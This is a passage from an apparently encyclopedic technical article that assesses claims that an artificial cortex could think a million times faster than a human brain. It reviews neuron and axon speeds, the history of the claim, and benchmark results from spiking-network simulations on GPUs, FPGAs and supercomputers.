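# Running an artificial cortex a million times faster than the brain: feasibility and consequences for AI risk

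## Where the factor of a million comes from

An artificial cortex is a proposed electronic machine that would do what the cortex does, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain that handles most perception, planning and language in humans. Since the 1980s, several writers have argued that such a machine could think about a million times faster than a person, because electronic parts respond about a million times faster than brain cells. In 2011, Jacob Cannell sketched a cortex made from memristors, electronic components whose resistance stores a value, and asked what would follow if somebody built one. The question matters for AI safety because a mind that did a year of thinking in half a minute would leave its human supervisors very little time to notice a problem and act on it.

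### Neurons, spikes and synapses

Neurons are the cells that carry signals in the brain. Each has branches that collect signals from other neurons and a long fibre, the axon, that carries its own signal away. That signal is a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). An axon meets another neuron at a junction called a synapse. Each arrival of a spike at a synapse, called a synaptic event, makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire its own spike. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, which is called plasticity, and this is how brains learn. *Numbers* (Ross, 2011) gives a minimum of 100 trillion synapses in a human brain.

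A neuron can fire up to 1,000 times a second, according to the American Museum of Natural History in *Neuron*, but it usually fires far more slowly. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews simulations of the tissue beneath one square millimetre of cortex, which has on the order of 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. In ten seconds of modelled time, that network produces about 2.47 million spikes, or roughly three per neuron per second. Each spike reaches several thousand synapses, so the same ten seconds contain about 9.6 billion synaptic events.

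Spikes also take time to travel. A slow axon carries them at 1 or 2 metres per second, according to ePsych. Ross puts the fastest axons in the human body at 268 miles per hour (about 120 metres per second). These run from the spinal cord to the muscles and are insulated by myelin, a fatty layer that speeds up the signal. People who make the million-fold argument usually don't mention that these axons are outside the cortex.

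### The ratio

A transistor is an electronic switch, and a modern chip contains billions of them. In a chip with a one-gigahertz clock, transistors can switch a billion times a second, once every nanosecond. Setting the length of a spike against the length of a clock tick gives

1 millisecond ÷ 1 nanosecond = 10⁻³ s ÷ 10⁻⁹ s = 10⁶, or one million.

Comparing signal speeds gives a similar factor. According to Discover's *Our Bodies' Velocities, By the Numbers*, electricity moves through copper wire at 96% of the speed of light, or about 290 million metres per second. That is about 2.4 million times as fast as the fastest axons, which carry signals at 120 metres per second. Intelligence Explosion's *Plenty of Room Above Us* gives a factor of four million because it uses a top axon speed of 75 metres per second.

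The ratio depends heavily on the neural figure used. The relevant one is how soon a neuron can respond to its inputs, which is on the order of milliseconds, because this limits how fast a chain of neurons can pass a result along. Using the average firing rate of three spikes per second instead of the length of a spike would put the ratio to a gigahertz clock above 300 million, but that rate doesn't measure how quickly a neuron can respond.

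### Subjective time

Subjective time is the amount of thinking a mind gets through, expressed as the time a human would need for it. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) distinguishes it from the feeling that time is passing quickly or slowly. A stimulant may make an hour feel longer, but it probably does little to change the speed of the brain's basic computations. A program that imitates a brain does more computation in an hour if it runs on a faster computer, and if it had a camera, the outside world would appear to it to move more slowly.

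A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so at a million-fold speed-up a subjective year takes 31.6 seconds, and one second of outside time equals a million subjective seconds, or 11.6 days.

| Speed-up | A subjective year takes | One outside second holds | One outside day holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 days | 20 seconds | 20 days |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 17 minutes | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 2.8 hours | 27 years |
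| 1,000,000 | 31.6 seconds | 11.6 days | 2,700 years |

### Who made the argument, and with what numbers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about engineering with single molecules, K. Eric Drexler compared electronics with the brain on both switching speed and signal speed. Drexler noted that experimental electronic switches already responded about a hundred million times faster than synapses, and that electronic signals travelled about a million times faster than nerve signals. Drexler used the smaller number, reasoning that signal speed would set the limit.

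Some people doubted the figure early on. In *The Joys Of Flesh*, a thread on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, one writer dismissed a million-fold speed-up as "bogus" and thought a hundred-fold realistic and a thousand-fold a stretch. Another thought a billion-fold was closer, because molecular machines would be much smaller than neurons and their signals would travel shorter distances. Neither writer could cite a working system as evidence.

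Jeff Hawkins, who designed handheld computers before turning to brain theory, argued in *On Intelligence* (2004, with Sandra Blakeslee) that intelligent machines could think as much as a million times faster than people because neurons work in milliseconds and silicon works in nanoseconds.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, made a more careful claim, about what physics permits. The fastest neurons fire 1,000 times a second, and the fastest axons carry signals at 150 metres per second, about a half-millionth of the speed of light. A synaptic operation uses about 15,000 attojoules (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules), while the thermodynamic minimum for an irreversible operation at room temperature is about 0.003 attojoules per bit. Yudkowsky concluded from these numbers that a brain of the same size could run a million times faster without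 cooling or exotic methods such as quantum computing.

A brain that ran a million times faster would perform a million times as many synaptic operations each second. To give off no more heat than before, it would have to use a millionth of the energy on each, or 0.015 attojoules. That is five times the minimum for a single bit, so the claim is within physical limits, though only narrowly if one synaptic operation takes more than a few bit operations. Existing hardware is very far from this efficiency. The most energy-efficient system in the comparison by Senk and colleagues uses 0.048 microjoules per synaptic event, about three million times Yudkowsky's figure for the brain.

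Yudkowsky wrote that at a millionfold speedup, a subjective year would take 31 seconds and a millennium eight and a half hours (it is closer to eight and three-quarters). Bostrom and Yudkowsky repeated both figures in 2011. In a sketch published that year, Cannell rounded the subjective year to 30 seconds. He also turned a statement about physical possibility into a forecast that a cortical circuit rebuilt in silicon should think at the silicon's clock rate, and that somebody might build one in the near future.

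In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the term that later writers use, "speed superintelligence", and defined it as a system that can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. The simplest example, in a passage that Milan reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, is a copy of a human brain in software on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. These figures hold up, since a five-hour afternoon at 10,000 times human speed contains almost six subjective years. Bostrom also says that a dropped teacup would take "several hours" to reach the carpet at that speed, which is too long, because a fall of one metre lasts 0.45 seconds, or about 75 subjective minutes. The passage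 supposes a speedup of a million and describes what it would mean.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more recent and lower estimate, a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a human. It compares transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire a hundred times a second, and assumes that the work of one spike takes a thousand transistor operations in a row.

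### Fast parts, fast networks and fast thought

"A million times faster" can describe components, a network made of them, or the thinking that the network does. The evidence for the components is very strong, because anyone can read a processor's clock speed off its data sheet. That evidence alone doesn't show that the network or its thinking would be a million times faster too.

Even a single neuron is more than a switch. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes a naive design in which every neuron is either firing or silent, and fixed circuitry works out which ones fire next. This device would run at transistor speed, but the supplement concedes that it would probably not do the work of a brain, because real spikes vary in how they rise and fade, and a machine with fixed rules could not learn. The supplement's allowance of a thousand operations covers the information that a spike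 carries. It leaves out the computation by which a neuron "decides" whether to spike, although the supplement considers it unlikely that this would need many more than a thousand steps in series. Nobody has established the number, and each tenfold increase in it would make the estimated speedup ten times smaller.

Ordinary digital simulation shows how the loss occurs. Senk and colleagues note that programs that advance a network in fixed time steps must update it at least every 0.1 milliseconds of modelled time. At a million-fold speed-up, each update would have to finish in 0.1 nanoseconds, a tenth of a tick of a one-gigahertz clock. Even if a chip with that clock could update every neuron and deliver every spike within a single tick, which no chip comes near doing, it would reach only a 100,000-fold speed-up. A million-fold speed-up therefore requires either a much faster clock or circuits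 that work continuously, without time steps.

The speedup is also limited by how fast signals can travel between parts of the network, and this limit depends on the machine's size. In a machine the size of a brain, speeding up the fastest axons a million times would require signals to travel at 150 million metres per second, half the speed of light. This is possible, which is why Bostrom and Yudkowsky could say that the brain need not shrink. In a machine ten times as wide, the same connections would need five times the speed of light, so their speedup could not exceed 200,000-fold. Connections that replace slow axons are much less constrained, because speeding up a signal of two metres per second a million times in a brain-sized machine requires only two million metres per second, under 1% of the speed of light. How tight the limit is in practice depends on how many of the cortex's long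 connections are fast and how compactly engineers can pack the hardware.

A person can form a thought and act on it in less than 150 milliseconds, according to *It feels instantaneous, but how long does it really take to think* in The Conversation, which gives the example of a sprinter who hears the gun and starts to run. Intelligence Explosion puts the longest chain of steps that the brain can manage in a rapid computation at about a hundred. The two figures are consistent if each step takes about 1.5 milliseconds. If every step ran a million times faster, the same thought would take 150 nanoseconds. The sprinter's start would not speed up that much, because part of the 150 milliseconds is spent building up force in the leg muscles. Any thinking that has to wait for a muscle, an instrument or another person can go no faster than whatever it waits for.

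Speed also doesn't change what kind of thinking a mind can do. In 1993 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge asked, in a passage that Bostrom and Yudkowsky quote, whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of "doggy living". A network with the wrong wiring would be worse than the dog's mind, since it would produce errors or noise a million times faster.

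### Simulation, emulation and the real-time factor

Whether the wiring is right depends on what the builders are trying to copy. A simulation reproduces the general activity of neural tissue, such as how often its neurons fire, while an emulation reproduces one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe the extreme case, an upload, which is a program derived from a scan of someone's brain and has roughly that person's memories, personality and patterns of thought.

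The difference between a simulation and an emulation is easy to underestimate. The model of a square millimetre of cortex that Senk and colleagues discuss passes its test when the statistics of its spikes match reference data. One study found that the test's measures of correlation between neurons stay the same even if every synapse in a group is given the group's average strength. This shortcut saves a great deal of memory in a simulation, but it would ruin an emulation, because much of what a brain has learned lies in the differences between its synapses. Speed records for simulations are therefore set on an easier task than emulation.

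Researchers state such records as a real-time factor, which is computing time divided by the biological time that the model covers:

real-time factor = T(wall clock) ÷ T(model).

A factor of 1 means that the model keeps pace with living tissue, and anything above 1 means that it runs slower. The fastest entry in the comparison by Senk and colleagues, a cluster of 35 reprogrammable chips called neuroAIx, has a factor of 0.05, so it gets through ten seconds of cortical activity in half a second. Its speed-up over biology, the inverse of the factor, is 20. (Computer scientists also use "speedup" for the gain from splitting one program across many processors, a separate quantity.)

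## Simulating one square millimetre of cortex

Most of what researchers know about simulating cortex at high speed comes from the model of one square millimetre that Senk and colleagues review. The model, which Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014, has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. At first, computers took several minutes to simulate one second of its activity, but the fastest digital machine now takes a twentieth of a second.

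The model became an informal benchmark because it is small enough to run on moderate hardware but still difficult to simulate. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (Kurth, Senk and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the smallest network with both a realistic number of synapses per neuron and a realistic chance, about one in ten, that two neurons connect. Smaller models have to leave out connections, which can change how the network behaves. Larger ones are less densely connected, so they are easier to simulate relative to their size.

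The neurons lie in four layers. Each layer has an excitatory population, whose spikes make other neurons more likely to fire, and an inhibitory population, whose spikes make them less likely to fire. The program connects neurons at random, with a separate probability for each pair of populations. A constant current or a stream of random spikes represents input from the rest of the brain.

### The model neuron

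Each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, one of the simplest models that still produces spikes. It has no branches and no chemistry, only a voltage V that changes according to

τ dV/dt = (E − V) + R I.

Here E is the resting voltage, I is the incoming current, R is the resistance of the cell's membrane, and τ is a time constant that sets how quickly the voltage responds. The term (E − V) is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest, while R I pushes it away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, and V returns to its reset value and stays there for a short recovery period. The current follows a similar rule, except that it jumps whenever a spike arrives, by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, and then fades.

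The values come from *Model description* by INM-6, the institute at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany that maintains the model. The resting and reset voltages are both −65 millivolts, the threshold is −50 millivolts, τ is 10 milliseconds and the recovery period is 2 milliseconds. A typical excitatory spike raises the voltage of its target by at most 0.15 millivolts, so a neuron at rest with no other input would need about a hundred such spikes at almost the same moment to fire. Inhibitory synapses are four times as strong as excitatory ones.

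Between spikes these equations have an exact solution, so a program can compute each time step without approximation. In a step of 0.1 milliseconds, the voltage moves 1% of the way back to rest and the current falls by 18%. INM-6 reduces the update to a small matrix with three non-zero entries, so each neuron needs three multiplications and a few additions. The full network needs about 230,000 multiplications per step, which is a light load for modern hardware and much less work than moving the spikes between neurons.

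### The simulation loop

Apart from some analog machines, the systems that run this model divide time into steps of 0.1 milliseconds and go through the same cycle in each:

1. Every processor updates the voltages and currents of the neurons it holds and checks which voltages have reached the threshold.
2. The processors collect the new spikes and send them to one another. The whole network produces about 25 spikes in an average step.
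3. Each processor looks up where the spikes go. A neuron has 3,873 outgoing synapses on average, and as many as 6,749, so 25 spikes lead to nearly 100,000 deliveries.
4. The processors wait until all of them have finished, and then start the next step.

A delivery usually doesn't take effect at once, because spikes take time to travel. The average delay in the model is 1.5 milliseconds for excitatory spikes and 0.75 for inhibitory ones. Many systems handle this with a ring buffer, a circular table with one slot for each upcoming step. The processor adds the synapse's strength to the slot for the step when the spike is due, and the neuron reads the total at that step. Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues (2023) point out in *neuroAIx-Framework* that this saves memory, because the machine stores only one sum per neuron and step, however many spikes arrive.

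The wait at the end of each step is harder to avoid. The shortest delay in the model is 0.1 milliseconds, so a spike from one step can affect another neuron in the next. Ten seconds of activity therefore takes 100,000 steps, which must run in order. More processors can share the work within a step, but they can't work on two steps at once.

Longer steps would reduce the number of rounds but make the results less accurate. The designers of SpiNNaker, a machine at the University of Manchester with many small, low-power processors, planned for steps of one millisecond. According to Senk and colleagues, the team that first ran the cortical model on it, in 2018, needed steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

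The load also varies from step to step. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Rhodes, Peres and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 17 excitatory and 8.3 inhibitory spikes per step during steady activity, with peaks of 55 and 38. A machine that could handle only the average would fall behind at every peak. This matters little for a standalone simulation, which can catch up later, but a robot or other device that interacts with the outside world in real time needs every step to finish on schedule.

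### Speed and energy since 2018

Senk and colleagues collected the results of the main attempts. In the table, NEST and GeNN are simulation programs. NEST runs on ordinary processors and has a separate version for graphics cards (GPUs), and GeNN generates code for GPUs. The INC-3000 and neuroAIx are built from reprogrammable chips called field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). A microjoule is a millionth of a joule.

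| Year | System | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event (microjoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 4.4 |
| 2018 | NEST, 12 server nodes | 2.465 | 9.941 |
| 2018 | GeNN, one Tesla V100 GPU | 1.838 | 0.47 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 | 0.601 |
| 2021 | NEST GPU, one RTX 2080 Ti | 1.055 | 0.25 |
| 2021 | GeNN, one Titan RTX GPU | 0.7 | not given |
| 2022 | NEST, 2 server nodes | 0.53 | 0.48 |
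| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, 345 FPGA nodes | 0.25 | 0.284 |
| 2023 | GeNN, one RTX 4090 GPU | 0.272 | 0.074 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGA boards | 0.05 | 0.048 |

SpiNNaker became 20 times faster in one year without any new chip. In 2018 each processor simulated about 80 neurons and also handled every spike sent to them. Random background input alone could bring a processor more than 300 messages per step, and spikes with delays above 1.6 milliseconds had to pass through extra processors. To be safe, the team allowed 400,000 clock cycles per step, which at 200 megahertz takes 2 milliseconds, 20 times too long for real time. Rhodes and colleagues gave different parts of the work to different groups of processors, so that several could handle incoming spikes at once. They also chose better starting voltages, because the original ones set off more than 4,000 spikes in the first step. After these changes,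 the machine ran in real time for 12 hours at a stretch.

The jump to 0.05 came mostly from better communication. The neuroAIx boards use older technology than graphics cards of the same year, with chips made on a 28-nanometre process, compared with 5 nanometres for the RTX 4090. The engineers built circuits dedicated to updating neurons, fetched synapse data from memory before it was needed, and added direct links between distant boards so that spikes made fewer stops. At this speed the cluster makes about 19 billion deliveries per second.

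The cluster also uses a lot of power for such a small piece of cortex. Each synaptic event uses 0.048 microjoules, so the 9.6 billion events in ten seconds of simulated activity use about 460 joules. The run lasts half a second, so the cluster draws roughly 920 watts. Senk and colleagues put the brain's consumption at 19 to 760 femtojoules per synaptic event (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), which is between 60,000 and 2.5 million times less than the cluster's. The brain's efficiency advantage may therefore be smaller than Yudkowsky's figure implies. The discussion of Cannell's design covers what this would mean for a whole cortex.

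Small differences between the energy figures don't mean much. An early estimate for the INC-3000, based on worst-case numbers from data sheets, was 0.783 microjoules per event, but a later measurement gave 0.284. Some runs also used the constant background current, which takes less computing than random spikes.

### Results after neuroAIx

Later systems have come close to this record but haven't beaten it. Schoefmann, Finkbeiner and Kunkel (2025), in *Accelerated cortical microcircuit simulations on massively distributed memory*, ran the full model 15 times faster than real time, a real-time factor of about 0.067. They used AI processors from the British company Graphcore, which spread their memory among the computing cores. They ran the model on the smallest set of processors that could hold it, and they expect more speed from storing the synapses at lower precision. Because these processors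 are programmable, changing the neuron model is much easier on them than on circuits built for one type of neuron.

In *NeuroRing*, Al Hafiz and Podobas (2026) chose small, cheap hardware. Their system runs the full model on two FPGAs with a factor of 0.83, using 83 watts and 0.073 microjoules per synaptic event. They also list a single-FPGA system from 2024 with a factor of 0.79 that uses only 0.021 microjoules per event, less than half as much as neuroAIx. So energy use has continued to fall since 2023, while the top speed has not changed. The model's maintainers keep a public list of results and invite new entries, in the *Performance benchmarking* section of the documentation for the model, which they call PD14. As of July 2026, it listed nothing faster than 0.05.

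### Why digital machines stall

Some delays in the loop are the same however little work there is to do. A message takes a certain time to cross a network link even if it contains a single spike. If such delays add up to a time L in every step, then

real-time factor ≥ L ÷ 0.1 milliseconds.

To run at 100 times real time, a machine has to complete each step in one microsecond. Senk and colleagues note that a message takes 5 microseconds over an older InfiniBand link, a type of connection common in supercomputers, and about 0.5 microseconds over a modern one. With one exchange per step, the older link would limit a machine to 20 times real time even if computing took no time, and the modern link would use half of the available microsecond.

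Graphics cards have a different problem, which is that the main processor takes at least 2.5 microseconds to start each kernel, or small program, that runs on the card. GeNN starts four kernels per step, which takes at least 10 microseconds and keeps the factor at about 0.1 or above. Its best run, on the RTX 4090, took about 27 microseconds per step, so starting kernels could account for more than a third of the time, and a faster card would not shorten that part. Combining the kernels might reduce this delay, but programmers use separate ones to make sure that all parts of the card finish one stage before any begins the next.

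Memory is also slow. The targets of a spike are scattered randomly across the network, so a processor constantly needs data that isn't in its cache, the small, fast memory next to each core. Kurth and colleagues tested this by running 64 threads on a machine with 128 cores. When they packed the threads together, 43% of cache accesses failed. When they spread the threads out so that each had more cache, failures fell to 25%, and the simulation ran faster than real time with half the cores idle.

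Adding hardware helps less and less as these delays take up a larger share of each step. Al Hafiz and Podobas ran a half-size version of the model on one FPGA and then on two. The second chip made the simulation only 1.43 times faster and raised the energy per synaptic event from 0.049 to 0.084 microjoules. They attributed most of the loss to the longer path that spikes had to travel and the link between the chips.

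Time spent outside the simulation can cancel the speedup. Al Hafiz and Podobas used the same system to solve Sudoku puzzles with a different network of 3,645 neurons, in which neurons that stand for conflicting digits suppress each other. The network reached the solution in half a second of model time, which the chip simulated in 0.06 to 0.07 seconds. But the full run took 0.53 to 0.57 seconds, so the user got the answer no sooner than from a network running at biological speed.

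At a million-fold speed-up, a step could last only 0.1 nanoseconds. Light travels three centimetres in that time, so even a perfect link could connect only processors very close together. Analog circuits avoid this limit, and BrainScaleS, an analog machine, runs a reduced version of the model 10,000 times faster than biology.

### How much faster digital hardware could get

Senk and colleagues think a factor of 0.01 is plausible for dedicated digital hardware. They estimate this by comparing speed with the process node, the figure in nanometres that labels each generation of chip manufacturing. Halving the node fits four times as many transistors in the same area, so the simulation should run four times faster if the software can use them all in parallel.

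The results for ordinary processors and graphics cards follow this pattern fairly well, but from a poor starting point, and Senk and colleagues doubt that such hardware will reach even a factor of 0.1 without much better algorithms. SpiNNaker and neuroAIx have a better starting point. SpiNNaker reached a factor of 1 with 130-nanometre chips, and the rule predicts 0.046 for the same design at 28 nanometres, almost exactly what neuroAIx achieved. By the same rule, a factor of 0.01 would need a node of about 13 nanometres, which chip makers passed years ago.

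This projection should be treated with caution. The line for dedicated hardware rests on two different machines, so the close match may be partly luck. It also assumes that a chip of a given size uses the same power at every node. This rule, called Dennard scaling, has held less and less since the 65-nanometre generation, as Senk and colleagues acknowledge. Above all, smaller transistors don't make messages between chips arrive sooner. Senk and colleagues call a suitable communication system "critical", and the projection holds only if somebody builds one that can deliver each step's messages within a microsecond.

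Even if the rule held forever, it would not make a million times real time possible, because that speed would require a node of about 0.13 nanometres, roughly half the distance between neighbouring atoms in a silicon crystal. Nobody in this field is trying to reach that speed. Senk and colleagues name 100 times real time as the next milestone, since it would be enough for most research. At that speed, simulating a day of brain activity would take about 14 minutes.

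### How researchers check the results

The network is so irregular that researchers don't expect two machines to produce the same spikes at the same times. The recommended test for correctness therefore compares three statistics: how often individual neurons fire, how irregular the gaps between their spikes are, and how strongly the activity of different neurons is correlated. The distributions of all three should match those from a trusted program, usually NEST.

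Senk and colleagues recommend 15 minutes of model time for this test, because the correlations are weak and can't be distinguished from chance in short runs. Ten seconds is enough for measuring speed. They also suggest averaging over at least ten versions of the network with different random numbers, and leaving out the first half second, before the activity settles. Recording the spikes is necessary for the accuracy test but can slow a machine down, so they advise switching it off when measuring speed. The groups have differed on many of these points, which makes close results hard to rank.

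The test reliably detects a broken simulation, but it is much weaker evidence that a machine could run a network that does something useful. Theorists can calculate each population's average activity and its fluctuations from a set of equations, without simulating individual neurons. The INC-3000 passed even though it doesn't store its synapses. It regenerates each connection with a random-number generator whenever a spike has to be delivered, which greatly reduces memory traffic. This method suits a random network but not an emulation, and the same is true of giving every synapse in a group the group's average strength.

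### Learning

None of the speeds in the table include learning. The model's synapses keep their initial strengths, and the network has no task to learn. To simulate plasticity, a machine would have to both read and update each synapse's stored strength as spikes pass through it. It would also have to track recent activity on both sides of each synapse, since many learning rules depend on spike timing.

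Some of the systems are better prepared for learning than others. NEST stores every connection separately and at high precision, so Kurth and colleagues could have switched learning on, though they didn't. A machine that generates its synapses from random numbers has nowhere to save changes to them. The neuroAIx and NeuroRing papers both list learning as future work.

This is a significant gap, because learning is one of the main reasons neuroscientists want faster simulations. Learning takes hours or days in a living brain, and at 20 times real time, a day would take 72 minutes to simulate. But Senk and colleagues expect simulations with learning to run slower than the current results suggest, even for one square millimetre, and they say today's best simulators still can't handle learning in larger models.

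## Simulating whole cortices, and emulating a particular brain

A human cortex has about 20 billion neurons, more than 250,000 times as many as the square-millimetre model. Supercomputers have simulated networks of that size since 2012, but every run with a published speed was slower than a living brain. These networks also don't copy any individual's brain wiring. Nobody has the data needed to copy any mammal's brain, so most attempts at emulation use worms and flies.

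### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025, a team led by Anton Arkhipov in Seattle and Tadashi Yamazaki in Tokyo presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer made up of 158,976 linked computers, called nodes. The Allen Institute, where Arkhipov works, describes the model as having almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, though the title of the team's conference paper gives nine million neurons.

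These neurons are much more detailed than the leaky integrate-and-fire units of the square-millimetre model. The program cuts each neuron's branches into short segments, called compartments, and gives each compartment i its own voltage:

C dVᵢ/dt = I(ions) + I(synapses) + Σⱼ gᵢⱼ (Vⱼ − Vᵢ).

C is the membrane's capacitance, the two I terms are the currents entering through ion channels and synapses, and the sum is the current flowing in from neighbouring compartments. Arkhipov told GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments. With 200 compartments each, nine million neurons have 1.8 billion voltages to solve for, and the ion channels add more equations.

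Fugaku needed at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Arkhipov called this impressive for a system of such size and complexity, because very detailed simulations, even much smaller ones, often run thousands of times slower than biology. To run a million times faster than biology, the same model would have to run 32 million times faster than it did on Fugaku.

Arkhipov estimates that a macaque's whole brain, with six billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku at this level of detail, but warns that running a brain model on a supercomputer doesn't make it complete or accurate. The mouse model has no plasticity and only crude sensory input. It also leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Arkhipov says that adding these properly would take much more data than anyone has.

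### The macaque model and the plan for JUPITER

Simpler neurons take less computation to simulate, so networks can be larger. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, tested a model of 32 areas of macaque cortex, most of them involved in vision. The model represents each area with a patch of one square millimetre, so it resembles 32 versions of the square-millimetre benchmark joined by long-range connections. It has 4.13 million integrate-and-fire neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. On 32 NVIDIA V100 graphics cards, one per area, it ran with a real-time factor of about 15.

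A single V100 ran the square-millimetre benchmark with a factor of 1.8. Each macaque patch has about two and a half times as many synapses, which might raise the factor to between four and five. The programs and the networks' activity also differ, so this comparison is rough. Still, much of the remaining threefold slowdown probably comes from moving spikes between cards, which Golosio and colleagues describe as the main bottleneck in large networks of simple neurons.

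Their own improvement was to network construction, the stage before the simulation starts. Building the connections directly on the graphics cards cut this stage from 686 seconds to 55.5. The simulation's speed hardly changed, with the factor going from 16 to 15.

Golosio and colleagues' largest run used a simpler network, in which every neuron receives 11,250 randomly chosen connections. It had 230.4 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, and used 1,024 graphics cards on the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. The computing centre's rules didn't allow larger runs, so the team used a dry run to estimate what larger networks would require. Each process (a copy of the program that controls one graphics card) builds its share of the network without contacting the others. The team could therefore run four processes on one node as if thousands of others existed, and measure the memory and time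 they took to build their shares. They concluded that all of Leonardo could hold 35 trillion synapses, about 10% of the number in a human cortex.

They then extrapolated to JUPITER, a newer supercomputer at the Jülich Research Centre with almost twice as many nodes and more memory per node. They estimate that it could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. By their own figure for the human cortex, that would be all of its neurons but less than a third of its synapses. The estimate concerns memory, and a dry run produces no spikes, so it doesn't indicate how fast the network would run.

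Press coverage blurred this distinction. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* reported that the team had "demonstrated" that such a network could run on JUPITER, but also described the simulation as still in preparation under Markus Diesmann, who helped create the square-millimetre model. The plan is to combine several models of smaller brain regions. Diesmann expects the result to be worth the effort because large networks can do things that small ones can't.

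As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the JUPITER run has taken place, and no speed for it is known. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like*, from mid-2026, describes four projects on the machine. One uses AI to map brain tissue from images, but none is a cortex-sized spiking simulation. This is only weak evidence that the run had not happened by then, since a supercomputer of this kind has many more than four users.

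### Networks the size of a human brain

Simulations with as many synapses as a human brain predate both projects. In 2009, IBM researchers simulated 1.6 billion neurons and almost nine trillion synapses, which they compared to a cat's cortex. The neuroscientist Henry Markram objected that the neurons were far too simple for such a comparison. In 2012, IBM ran 530 billion even simpler neurons with 137 trillion synapses, 1,542 times slower than real time. IBM was testing a chip design and didn't present the network as a realistic brain. In 2013, a Japanese and German team ran 1.73 billion neurons on Japan's K computer, which took 40 minutes to simulate one second.

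Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran the newest human-sized simulation, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. They used 11.2 million processor cores across 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, China. LineShine ranked first in the TOP500 list of supercomputers in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026).

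The main phase took about 2,900 seconds of computing. Feng and colleagues don't say how much biological time this covered, so readers can't calculate a real-time factor from the paper. The run would have matched the brain's speed if it covered 48 minutes of activity, and would have been 290 times slower if it covered ten seconds.

The distance from each result to a million-fold speed-up, in powers of ten, is

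6 + log₁₀(real-time factor).

| Year | Network | Neurons | Synapses | Real-time factor | Powers of ten short of a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | IBM chip design | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,542 | 9.2 |
| 2013 | K computer | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 2,400 | 9.4 |
| 2023 | Square millimetre, on neuroAIx | 77,169 | 0.3 billion | 0.05 | 4.7 |
| 2025 | Macaque visual areas | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 15 | 7.2 |
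| 2025 | Mouse cortex | 9–10 million | 26 billion | up to 32 | 7.5 |
| 2026 | Human-sized, on LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | not stated | unknown |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the neurons range from IBM's very simple units to the mouse model's branching cells. But every large network with a known speed is at least ten million times too slow to reach the target of a million times the brain's speed.

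### Why more machines make a network larger more easily than faster

Enlarging a network is relatively easy because a neuron has a few thousand synapses whether the network is large or small. If the number of nodes grows in proportion to the number of neurons, the work per node stays about the same. Computer scientists call this weak scaling, and it worked well on LineShine. When Feng and colleagues increased the number of nodes from 144 to 18,432 and enlarged the network in proportion, the computing time stayed between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds. The time spent waiting for messages grew moderately, so efficiency was 91%.

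Speeding up the simulation of a network means dividing the same neurons among more nodes, which is called strong scaling. Each node then has less to compute, but it still has to exchange spikes with the others. At first, the nodes can exchange spikes while they compute. With the whole brain, four times as many nodes made the simulation about 3.8 times faster. With half a brain, going from 2,304 nodes to 9,216 made it 3.7 times faster. But doubling again to 18,432 nodes made it only about 50% faster, because communication now took longer than the computing.

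The spike messages are also too small to use the network links efficiently. LineShine's links work best with packets of several kilobytes, but the average spike message had only 357 bytes, and each process had to send its messages to about 19,000 others. The simulation sustained 24.44 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second), about a ninetieth of the 2,198 petaflops that LineShine sustained on the benchmark for the TOP500 ranking. Faster arithmetic would therefore speed up a program like this one only slightly.

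Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by using the brain's transmission delays. A spike that takes 7 milliseconds to reach a distant region in the model doesn't have to reach the other node at once. Their program sends urgent spikes first, bundles the others into larger packets and forwards them while the processors are busy. This improved the whole application's performance by between 59% and 262% compared with standard communication software.

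Message times still limit the speed, as they do for the square-millimetre model, but here the shortest delay d between two nodes takes the place of the 0.1-millisecond step. If a message takes a time L, then

speed-up ≤ d ÷ L.

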